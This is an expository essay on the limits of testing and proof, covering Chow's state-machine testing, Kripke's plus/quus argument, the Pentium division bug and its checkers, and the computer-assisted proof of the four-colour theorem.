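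He tried the method by hand on three systems. For part of a process-control system with five states and four inputs, it produced 48 test sequences and uncovered a subtle error. Tests that exercised every transition, or even every pair of successive transitions, could have missed it. In all three trials he assumed that the correct design had no more states than the one he was testing. He wrote that people must use their judgment to estimate the number of states in the correct design, since nobody has access to it.

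### The price of each extra state

A machine with three states can pass all five tests and still be wrong. Suppose pressing 0 in the starting state takes it to an extra state, where it answers 0 correctly but answers 1 with "even". It is then wrong on the sequence 01. None of the five tests has a 1 after an initial 0, so none reveals the fault.

To allow for a third state, the tester inserts up to one arbitrary key press in the middle of each test. This adds six sequences (000, 010, 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110), and 010 exposes the faulty machine. One more key press is enough for one more state because, as Chow proved, each further input allowed before the sequences in *W* separates at least one more state until all the machine's states have been distinguished.

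For the even-or-odd machine, each extra state slightly more than doubles the number of tests, which is 3 × 2^(*m* − 1) − 1.

| States allowed (*m*) | Tests needed by Chow's method |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 1,535 |
| 20 | 1,572,863 |

The growth is faster for machines with more keys, because each extra input in the middle can be any key. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives this exponential growth as the reason such testing typically takes so much work. Much less testing is needed without extra states. Lee and Yannakakis put the total length of the tests at no more than a constant multiple of *pn*³, where *p* is the number of different inputs.

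No testing method can avoid this growth in general. The device that fails after 27182818 needs only ten states, while a correct one needs two. Eight of the ten track how much of the code the user has entered, from none to seven digits, and the other two take over once the user departs from it. A builder could make a similar device for each of the 100 million possible codes. Only a test that begins with a device's own code exposes it, and each test begins with only one eight-digit sequence. A tester who must allow for any machine with up to ten states therefore needs at least 100 million tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a builder can even plant faults that no feasible test will find.

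### Where the bound comes from

The five tests prove the even-or-odd machine correct only if it is known to have at most two states. Its answers can't establish that limit, because by Moore's argument some larger machine would have given the same answers. The limit is therefore knowledge about the inside of the machine. Peleska (2008) accordingly calls Chow's theorem a result about "grey-box" testing. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) likewise treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box.

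A tester can bound the number of states without understanding how the machine works. If she opens the case and counts five relays, each either open or closed, and finds nothing else that could store information, she knows without tracing any wires that there are at most 32 states. But this bound is far too high to be of much use. For the even-or-odd machine, it requires more than six billion tests, which would take about seventy-five days at a thousand a second. To reduce that to five tests, she would have to learn that 30 of the 32 combinations never occur or make no difference, and for that she would probably have to trace the wires.

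Lee and Yannakakis instead make the common assumption that faults do not increase the number of states. This is reasonable if the likely faults are slips in carrying out a design, such as a wire that leads to the wrong relay, but it is a poor assumption about a device whose builder may have hidden something in it. The method also assumes that the reset works and that the machine stays the same during the tests, which are also claims about its internal workings. When the reset is unreliable, the only efficient methods that Lee and Yannakakis report use random choices and produce an adequate test with high probability rather than certainty.

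### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar difficulty about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he set out an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke presented the argument as it had struck him, without endorsing it.

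Suppose a woman who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says she should have answered 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke called quus. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines *x* quus *y* as the ordinary sum if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both functions. She may say she is applying the same rule as before, but the finite set of examples she gave herself does not determine which rule that was. If she replies that adding means counting two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

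Kripke's problem closely resembles Moore's result, since in both cases a finite record fits more than one rule. But Moore's experimenter could get the information she lacks by opening the device. Kripke's sceptic lets the woman appeal to any fact about herself, including her past behaviour and whatever was in her mind, and asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. If no fact does, nobody can find one by looking inside.

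Kripke considered whether a machine that embodies a rule could settle which rule is being followed. He replied that a real machine is finite and can take only finitely many numbers, so many different rules fit everything it will ever do. Its gears may also slip or its wires melt. The physical machine alone does not determine whether this is a malfunction, because that depends on what the designer intended. For example, an eight-digit calculating machine may display eight zeros when someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. It could be an adding machine that has run out of digits, or a machine that correctly finds the remainder after dividing a sum by 100 million. An engineer who examined every wheel could explain how the machine produced the zeros but still not know whether they were a mistake.

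Many of Kripke's critics reply that a person's dispositions determine what she means. Even before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, the woman was disposed to answer 125, whereas someone who meant quus would have been disposed to answer 5. Her dispositions therefore distinguish addition from quus, which her past answers could not do. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. On a crude version of the account, someone who regularly forgets to carry would mean some function other than addition, and her answers would be correct for that function.

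Defenders of the account can answer that they mean dispositions under ideal conditions, with enough time, memory and opportunity to check. Scientists describe gases and falling bodies in idealised terms, and no one objects. Kripke doubted that defenders could say which conditions are ideal without already assuming that the woman means plus. The account also faces another difficulty. Following a rule, as Reiland's *Rule‐Following II* describes it, seems to constrain what one ought to do, while a disposition concerns only what one would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* discusses dispositional accounts alongside non-reductionism, the view that meaning plus is a fact that needs no explanation in other terms.

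The dispositional reply is more convincing for machines than for people, because the people who write a machine's specification have already said what it ought to do, and an engineer can learn what it would do by inspecting it. If she opens an adding machine and finds that it adds digit by digit and has no part that handles numbers of 57 or more differently, she has good grounds to rule out quus. Kripke's argument still applies to the specification, which also contains only a finite number of words and examples.

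### What a program's text can settle

Inspecting the internal workings of a computer program means reading its text. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can correctly decide, from the text of any given program, whether the program meets a given specification. His theorem covers every specification of what a program computes that some programs meet and others don't.

The even-or-odd task shows why. Suppose a procedure could tell from any program's text whether the program always correctly reports the number of 1s as even or odd. For any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, does the even-or-odd task correctly. The new program would meet the specification exactly when Q finishes, so the procedure's answer would also tell us whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can decide this for every program,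 so the supposed procedure cannot exist.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove particular programs correct. For example, a program can report whether the user has entered an even or odd number of 1s by storing a single digit. The digit starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 whenever the user enters a 1, and the program prints "even" if the digit is 0 and "odd" if it is 1. The digit is right at the start because there have been no 1s. If it is right before an input, it is right afterwards, because entering a 0 changes neither the count nor the digit, and entering a 1 adds one to the count and switches the digit. The program is therefore correct for a sequence of any length. Programmers can also write with such a proof in mind and avoid programs whose behaviour they cannot explain.

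The theorem also concerns programs that can use unlimited memory. For finite-state machines, a general procedure exists if the tester has a complete table of the states and what each key does in them. She follows the specification and the machine side by side from their starting states and compares their answers for every pair of states they can reach together. For the device with the eight-digit code, there are at most twenty such pairs and ten keys, so she needs at most 200 comparisons to find the fault, compared with up to 100 million trials from outside.

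## The Pentium division error

On 13 June 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found that his program's count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published figure. He was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. He had divided the work among several computers, one of which had Intel's new Pentium processor. In *Pentium FDIV flaw*, Nicely (2011) explains that his program recalculated some numbers that other mathematicians had published. It also calculated each reciprocal twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit (the circuit that handles fractions) and once with a slower method that used whole numbers.

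Nicely spent the summer looking for mistakes in about 3,000 lines of code. He found a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, and for some time thought it explained everything. But in October the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from that of an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the search to a single pair of primes and found that the Pentium got 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 wrong. His whole-number method also gave a slightly wrong result, apparently because it used the floating-point unit for a few steps.

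To rule out other causes, Nicely repeated the division in another programming language, in a spreadsheet, and on two more Pentiums, one of them on display in an office supply shop. All three Pentiums gave the wrong answer, and the 486s gave the right one. Intel's engineers had found the fault some months earlier but had not announced it. After he publicised it, the company at first offered new chips only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. In December it agreed to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

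### How a missing 2 became a remainder of 256

The worst known error comes from dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. The answer is 1.33382045 to eight decimal places, but a faulty Pentium gives 1.33373907. If the user multiplies the quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracts the product from 4,195,835, the result should be 0, but on a faulty Pentium it is 256.

The Pentium does long division in base 4, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative digits let it correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high. In decimal, for example, if you divide 87 by 3 and guess 3 for the tens digit, you subtract 90 and are left with −3. A units digit of −1 corrects this, since 30 − 1 = 29. The Pentium can therefore choose each digit from a rough estimate. It uses the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up the digit in a table of 2,048 cells, subtracts that digit times the divisor,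 multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. In the faulty chips, five cells that should have contained 2 contained 0.

For the division above, the chip first scales the two numbers by powers of 2, to about 1.0004 and 1.5. After eight steps the remainder is about 3.94. The next digit should be 2, so the chip should subtract 3 (twice 1.5), leaving 0.94, then multiply by 4 to get 3.77. Instead it finds a 0 in the table, subtracts nothing, and multiplies 3.94 by 4. The result, 15.77, is too large for the register, which holds only values from −8 to 8. It wraps round, as a car's mileage counter does, and becomes −0.23.

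The chip has lost 16, and the remaining steps cannot recover it. The chip had scaled the original dividend down by a factor of 4,194,304 and has since multiplied by 4 nine times, a total factor of 262,144. At the scale of the numbers the user entered, the loss is 16 × 4,194,304 ÷ 262,144 = 256.

Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed floating-point units, worked out most of this without opening a chip. He studied the wrong answers that people had posted on the internet and wrote a model of the divider that reproduced them all and predicted a new one. A finite record of answers always fits more than one machine, by Moore's argument. Coe still succeeded because he could assume that Intel had used a division method engineers knew, and because the errors exposed intermediate steps that correct answers would have hidden.

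He also guessed that the table had six columns. Vaughan Pratt, who also devised the certificates for primes, points out in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (2005) that the chip's errors fitted both a six-column table and a sixteen-column one. Ken Shirriff examined the transistors under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found sixteen columns.

The microscope evidence also cast doubt on Intel's account of the cause. In *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when it copied the table into the hardware. Shirriff found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless because no division ever reaches them. The gaps follow a boundary line that was an eighth of a unit too low, so he thinks the table was wrong before the script copied it. This explanation fits the gaps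 much better than a copying error does, and Pratt had suspected the same mistake.

Every Pentium contained a circuit for testing this table. The circuit read every cell and calculated a checksum, a short number that would almost certainly change if any cell held the wrong value. The faulty chips passed because their cells held the values Intel had intended.

### What random testing could have found

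Errors are rare even though five of the 2,048 cells are bad, because the chip reaches those cells only after several unlikely steps in a row. Intel put the rate at about one error in 9 billion random divisions. If each division has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent divisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Pratt estimates that a Pentium took 75 minutes to perform 9 billion divisions, which gives the times below.

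| Random divisions | Chance of at least one error | Time on one Pentium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11% | 8 minutes |
| 9 billion | 63% | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 27 billion | 95% | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 41 billion | 99% | 5 hours 45 minutes |

An afternoon of random testing on a finished chip would therefore probably have exposed the fault, provided that something checked each answer. According to *Undocumented Corner*, a 1995 magazine column, the programmer Andreas Kaiser ran a similar test after the news broke. His computer calculated about 25 billion reciprocals of random numbers over a day, and 23 were wrong. Intel's rate would suggest about three, but that rate was for dividing random pairs of numbers, and Kaiser was dividing 1 by random numbers.

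Before a chip exists, engineers have to test a simulation of it, which is far slower than testing the chip itself. They usually choose tests to exercise each part of the design. Pratt noted that if the designers wrongly believe no division can reach a certain cell, they will not write a test for it. Random inputs are more likely to reach that cell, since they don't depend on the designers' belief.

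A run of 27 billion random divisions without an error would have supported the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that errors occur in fewer than one in 9 billion such divisions, but it would not have shown that the divider was correct. Nicely counts about 2.28 × 10^47 possible pairs of numbers at the chip's highest precision, of which roughly 3 × 10^37 give a wrong answer. A fault that affected only a billion of those pairs would go undetected in any feasible amount of random testing.

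### The numbers people actually divide

Intel assumed that a typical user performs 1,000 divisions a day on random numbers, and concluded that such a user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) estimated that a spreadsheet user would encounter one every 24 days.

IBM argued that the numbers in spreadsheets are far from random. A dangerous divisor has a long run of 1s in its binary form, which happens when a number lies just below certain round values. The number 3 is harmless, but a computer that subtracts 1.1 from 4.1 gets a dangerous divisor just below 3, because it cannot store either number exactly in binary. When IBM's researchers added and subtracted random prices below ten dollars, about one result in 300 was a divisor that could cause an error. Because the error also depends on the dividend, they estimated one wrong answer in 100 million divisions.

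That makes errors 90 times as frequent as Intel had said, but the two companies' forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. The rest of the difference comes from IBM's assumption that a user performs 4.2 million divisions a day. The companies therefore disagreed mostly about how often users perform divisions, and IBM had an interest in a high estimate because it sold a competing processor.

Pratt's experiments support IBM's point about the numbers. He started with 1 and repeatedly added, subtracted, multiplied and divided the results at random. In 50 million divisions he saw 12 errors, or about one in 4 million. When he "bruised" small whole numbers by subtracting a millionth from each, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 should be about 0.33333329, but the Pentium gives 0.333329. Shirriff considers such examples contrived,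 because a person who starts with slightly inaccurate numbers has little reason to object to slightly more inaccuracy. This is a fair reply to Pratt's bruised integers, but a shopkeeper's computer can introduce a slight inaccuracy just by subtracting $1.10 from $4.10.

Nicely thought Intel's estimate more realistic, if a little optimistic. Nobody else among roughly a million users had reported the error in over a year. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), by the makers of the mathematical program Mathematica, says that their large set of routine tests never ran into it naturally. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a wrong fifth digit in a spreadsheet is hard to notice, and Nicely conceded that users might simply be sloppy. He had better evidence from his own workplace, which left two faulty Pentiums in public use for five years and offered a reward, which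 nobody collected, for finding an error in ordinary work.

The rate of "one error in 9 billion" depends on how the numbers are chosen as well as on the chip. A tester who samples from one distribution learns little about how often errors will occur for a user whose numbers come from another.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Testers can run billions of divisions in an afternoon because each one takes less than a millionth of a second. An aircraft's control system has to respond to events as they happen, and its failures can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed.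 Running 10,000 copies together would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the requirement were ten times less strict, at one failure in a billion hours, the expected wait with a single copy would be about 114,000 years.

Engineers have tried to avoid this wait by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

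Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that three particular versions almost never fail together would again take far too long.

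Nicely's comparison of a Pentium with a 486 was a kind of majority vote, but it exposed the error only because the 486 divides by a different method. Two Pentiums would have given the same wrong result.

Butler and Finelli's argument is hard to refute if the only evidence is observed failures. It shows that nobody can measure the reliability of such systems this way, not that the systems are unreliable. The evidence has to come from another source, which for some problems can be the answers themselves.

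### Checking and repairing each quotient

A user who checks every quotient by multiplying it back does not need to know how often the chip fails. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) turned this practice into a general theory. Its checker is a program that examines another program's answer to one input. The checker may make random choices and may run the other program on additional inputs it chooses. If the program is right on every input, the checker must accept the answer with high probability. If the answer is wrong, the checker must reject it with high probability, however the program works internally. If the answer is right but the program fails on some other input, the checker may accept or reject the answer.

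The program does not have to supply a certificate or anything else beyond its usual answers. Blum also wanted the checker to run faster than any known program for the problem. Otherwise someone could "check" a program by solving the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake, roughly as happened with Nicely's whole-number method.

Division is easy to check. The checker multiplies the quotient by the divisor, subtracts the product from the dividend, and rejects the quotient if the difference is too large to be a rounding error. For the worst Pentium error, the difference would be 256, when rounding should leave less than a billionth. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, suggested building such checkers into hardware and software to run throughout a machine's working life, along with correctors that repair wrong answers.

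A corrector can repair a division by multiplying both numbers by the same factor, which leaves the quotient unchanged. With a factor of 15/16, the chip divides 3,933,595.3125 by 2,949,119.0625. The new divisor is no longer just below a dangerous value, so the lookup avoids the empty cells and the chip gives the right answer. The corrector can check the new quotient in the same way and try another factor if the check fails.

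Cleve Moler and Terje Mathisen used this trick in a workaround for real Pentiums. Their first version multiplied each quotient back and rescaled the numbers if the remainder was not small. They had trouble deciding what counted as small, because they wanted every answer to be correct to the last bit. The final version checks the divisor before dividing and multiplies both numbers by 15/16 if it finds the run of 1s that can trigger the fault. Nicely estimated that this reduced the machine's speed by perhaps 20 per cent. This version avoids the difficulty about small remainders, but it depends on Coe's knowledge of the fault and would miss any other, including undiagnosed ones that multiplying back would catch.

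Correctors can work even when the user's numbers are not random, as Blum had shown with Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld. Suppose a circuit multiplies two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeps only the last two digits of the product. It is wrong for one pair in a thousand, including 7 × 13. The user picks two random numbers, say 52 and 38, and splits 7 into 52 + 55 and 13 into 38 + 75, again keeping only the last two digits of each sum. She then uses the circuit to multiply each part of 7 by each part of 13, which gives four products.

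| Product | Last two digits |
|---|---|
| 52 × 38 | 76 |
| 52 × 75 | 00 |
| 55 × 38 | 90 |
| 55 × 75 | 25 |

They add up to 191, so the answer is 91. Each of the four pairs was equally likely to be any pair, so the chance that the circuit got any of them wrong is at most four in a thousand. A circuit that is usually right on random inputs therefore gives her a good chance of a right answer on the input she cares about. She can make the risk of error as small as she likes by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

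The checker also has to work. A user who checks a Pentium's division by multiplying back on the same chip relies on its multiplier and subtractor. These did not share the divider's fault, but the user needs grounds for believing that.

### Proving the divider correct

People who knew how the divider worked could also make claims about every division at once. Edelman (1996) proved that when a faulty Pentium divides two numbers between 1 and 2, its answer is never off by more than 0.00005. No practical number of tests could have established that limit.

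A similar proof could show that a divider has no fault. It would have to establish that, whatever the starting numbers, every cell the chip can reach contains a digit that keeps the next remainder within bounds. For the Pentium, the attempt would have failed at the five empty cells. Pratt warns, however, that people who have checked a proof by hand may feel so reassured that they see little point in a machine check, and he says that manual verification has "negative value". This seems too harsh, because Edelman's argument was itself written for human readers, but a proof that contains an unnoticed mistake can discourage testing.

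Intel's competitor AMD had a machine check a proof that the division algorithm of its AMD5K86 processor was correct. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the Correctness of the Kernel* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1996) describes the algorithm, which first estimates the reciprocal of the divisor, improves the estimate twice, and uses it to calculate four large digits of the quotient. The proof covers only the algorithm, which AMD's engineers still had to implement in transistors.

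By 2009 Intel was verifying much more of the design this way. In *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation*, Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel report that they made formal proof the main way of validating the part of the Core i7 that carries out its basic operations. For that part, they replaced the usual tests, which aim to exercise as much of the design as possible, with symbolic simulation, in which a program runs a model of the circuit with variables in place of 0s and 1s. If the inputs are *a* and *b*, the output is a formula such as "1 if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1", and the program compares this with the specification. One run then covers every combination of inputs. The work took about twenty person-years, and the team judged it competitive with testing. They were assessing their own project, but the division error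 had cost Intel $475 million, so the company had a strong reason not to drop tests lightly.

### A correct design in a faulty chip

The American philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no such proof can guarantee what a machine will do. A proof concerns an abstract object, such as an algorithm or a model of a circuit, and only experience can show that a physical chip behaves like the model. The proof that a divider is correct therefore depends on the unstated premise that each transistor switches when it should.

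Fetzer is right about this, but the objection hardly applies to the Pentium's fault. The transistors in every chip did what the design required, but the design was wrong, and a proof would have addressed that mistake.

Other faults fit his argument better. Shirriff describes some early 386 processors that sometimes multiplied incorrectly under particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. The layout left too little electrical margin, and a proof that treated every signal as a clean 0 or 1 would not have revealed this flaw. After 1994, Nicely encountered machine errors on more than fifty other occasions, with causes such as defective memory chips and disk faults. In several cases he had no reason to suspect the result until a second computer gave a different one.

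An individual processor can also be faulty even if its design is correct. In *Cores That Don't Count* (2021), Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few faulty cores, the processing units on a chip, per several thousand of the company's machines. These cores miscalculated without any warning, and some began to do so only after long use, which neither a proof of the design nor a factory test could rule out.

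An output check can catch such errors, but the result can depend on which core runs the check. One of Google's cores made a consistent mistake when it encrypted data. When the same core decrypted the result, it made the matching mistake and recovered the original data, so the obvious check passed. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

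## The four-colour theorem, proved by computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with about 1,200 hours of computing, and nobody could check the whole proof by hand. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Neighbours must share a stretch of border, not just a point, and each country must be in one piece. Francis Guthrie conjectured the result in 1852 after colouring the counties of England. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, lists Peirce among the mathematicians who worked on it over the following century.

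Anyone can check a coloured map by confirming that the regions on either side of each border have different colours. But there are infinitely many maps, so no number of coloured examples can prove the theorem, and a critic has to judge a general argument.

### Kempe's mistake

The English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He assumed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest countries, so that four colours are enough for every map with fewer. He then tried to show that such a map could not exist.

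Kempe could assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. If the map has *F* countries (counting the surrounding sea), *E* borders and *N* corners, Euler's formula gives *N* − *E* + *F* = 2. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3*N* = 2*E*. Together these equations give 2*E* = 6*F* − 12. Each border belongs to two countries, so a country has on average 6 − 12/*F* borders. This is less than six, so at least one country has five or fewer neighbours.

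If that country has two or three neighbours, we can shrink it to a point, colour the smaller map, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. If it has four neighbours, they may be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it, leaving no colour free. Kempe started from the red neighbour and collected every country he could reach through only red and green ones. If this chain doesn't include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it makes red available. If it does, the chain separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue-yellow chain that starts from the blue neighbour makes blue available.

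For a country with five neighbours, Kempe needed two such swaps. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that one swap can alter the chain the other depends on. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years, and they took most of another century to repair it.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

The repair kept Kempe's plan but replaced the single country with larger groups of countries, which mathematicians call configurations. A configuration is reducible if an argument like Kempe's shows that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every smallest counterexample would contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in one.

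In 1913 the American mathematician George Birkhoff showed that a certain group of four five-sided countries is reducible. A ring of six countries surrounds the group. As Wilson explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), there are 31 essentially different ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend directly to the four countries inside, and swaps like Kempe's turn each of the other 15 into one that does. So if the rest of the map can be coloured with four colours, the whole map can be too.

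To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians use a method called discharging, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented. They give each country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. By the equation above, the charges on the whole map add up to 12. They then move charge between countries, keeping the total the same. If a map that avoided the set would end up with no positively charged country, no such map can exist, because its charges must still add up to 12.

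For example, discharging can prove that a smallest counterexample must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Kempe had already ruled out countries with fewer than five sides. Suppose the map contains neither pair, and let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours, which must all have at least seven sides. The pentagon's charge falls from 1 to 0, and hexagons stay at 0. A seven-sided country starts with −1 and has at most three pentagons around it, since no two pentagons touch, so it stays negative. An eight-sided country starts with −2 and receives at most 8/5, and larger countries end up further below zero. The total would then be at most 0, which contradicts the total of 12.

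This small set does not prove the theorem, because neither pair is reducible. Appel and Haken needed a set with many more configurations, most of them much larger.

### 1,482 configurations

Appel and Haken described their search in a 1977 article for *Scientific American*. They carried out the final discharging by hand, changing its rules about 500 times, whenever it led to a part of the map that was hard to reduce. They tested whether configurations were reducible using programs they had developed with a graduate student, John Koch. The published set contains 1,482 configurations, with rings of up to 14 countries. A ring of 14 has 199,291 essentially different colourings. Wilson reports their estimate that a person working full-time would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

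The handwritten part was daunting too. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and Haken recalled that repairing the rest took only five days. He found this reassuring, since a configuration that turned out not to be reducible would be easy to replace. That is a good reason to believe the theorem, but a weaker reason to accept the published proof, which requires all 1,482 of its configurations to be reducible.

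For the proof to hold, the reducibility programs had to be sound, but they did not have to be complete. If a program missed a reducible configuration, the only loss was the time spent looking for a replacement, but if it passed one that was not reducible, the proof had a gap. In 1971, a mistake of this kind had made the theorem appear proved. Yoshio Shimamoto of the Brookhaven laboratory showed that the whole theorem would follow if a single configuration, later known as the horseshoe, passed a standard test of reducibility. Heesch recognised it as one on his list of configurations that had passed. Shimamoto asked for another run, and after 26 hours the horseshoe failed the test.

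The journal's referees checked the proof without relying on the original programs. Jean Mayer worked through the discharging with Appel, and Frank Allaire checked the reducibility calculations with his own program.

### Tymoczko's experiment

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of evidence. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it all and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this with the reducibility calculations. Tymoczko concluded that the proof had a gap, filled with "the results of a well-thought-out experiment".

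Tymoczko divided the appeal to the computer into two claims. The first is that if a machine with this program reports success for every configuration, then every configuration is reducible. The second is that such a machine ran and reported success for every configuration. This second claim describes an event, so people can know it only from experience. Tymoczko inferred that they also know the four-colour theorem from experience, unlike the theorems they prove by reasoning alone.

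Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check a proof and doesn't affect whether it is a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that proofs had always contained calculations, and that anyone who accepts a long calculation relies on whoever did it. Wilson quotes a similar point from the mathematician Ted Swart, that people get tired and computers do not. These replies are convincing, though limited. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers during a proof also trusts a process that she doesn't survey all at once. Kempe's readers surveyed every line of his proof without seeing the mistake.

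Tymoczko's two claims are still worth separating because they fail for different reasons. A programmer's mistake makes the claim about the program false, while a faulty processor can make the report of the run misleading. Running the same program on another computer may expose a faulty processor, but will repeat any mistake in the program.

Other critics complained that the proof did not explain why four colours are enough. *On the Four Color Problem* puts this complaint strongly, arguing that a decent proof must at least explain its result. Mathematicians may reasonably want a proof that does so, but the complaint gives no reason to think that this one contains a mistake.

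### Relying on a machine as on another mind

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's conclusion. He began by arguing that when a person tells you something you understand, you are entitled to believe it unless you have a stronger reason not to. You do not first need evidence that the speaker is reliable, because an intelligible statement is itself a sign of a rational source. You have to hear or read the statement, but on his view the hearing or reading is not part of your justification for believing it.

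Burge extended this account to computers. Their output is intelligible and reflects the rationality of the people who designed and programmed them, even if the machines have none of their own. Someone who accepts a theorem because a computer proved it can therefore have knowledge whose justification does not rest on experience, although she may turn out to be wrong.

This may be right about the kind of knowledge she has, but it doesn't help much in deciding how far to trust a particular program. Before Nicely published his results, the owner of a faulty Pentium had the same entitlement as the owner of a sound 486. Burge also allowed that good reasons for doubt can defeat an entitlement, and most people who have written a program know how easily mistakes get into one. A mathematician with that experience needs evidence about the specific program she is relying on.

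### Proofs that nobody reads

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different difficulty in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979), which attacked the idea that programmers should prove their programs correct. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work. Proofs about programs, they said, are long and dull, so nobody reads them and this process never begins. In *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), Lipton described Appel and Haken's proof as one that a human could not check.

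The history of the theorem partly supports them. Colleagues found Kempe's mistake, though it took them eleven years, but the checking of Appel and Haken's proof stalled. When Haken's son Armin lectured on it at Berkeley, listeners over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculations. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994) that they started to read the proof in 1993 and soon gave up. Like the younger listeners, they were bothered less by the need for a computer than by the hand-checked part, which, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked in full.

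They spent a year making a new proof on the same plan, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. This time they also wrote the longest part of the discarging argument, about 13,000 lines, in a form that a program could check. The calculations took a little over three hours on a workstation, and they made all the programs and data public. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote his own programs in another language and found no discrepancies when he ran them on a 486 and a Pentium, the combination that had exposed the division error.

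Programs thus became part of the social process that De Millo and his co-authors had described. Independent programs are much better evidence than repeated runs of a single program, but two programmers can still misread the same sentence in a paper. The new proof also contained steps that no program checked. For instance, Robertson and colleagues relied on a "folklore" theorem about fitting a configuration into a map and left out its proof, which they called straightforward but lengthy.

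### Proving the checking program correct

Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), objected that running code several times on the same input cannot reveal the programmer's mistakes, which are the most common cause of error. In 2000 he and his colleagues set out to prove part of Robertson's code correct. They used Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025), a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs and helps people write them. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps.

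They proved that the code met their specification, but the specification might not have matched what the rest of the argument needed. They could settle this only by formalising the whole theorem, which they did by 2005.

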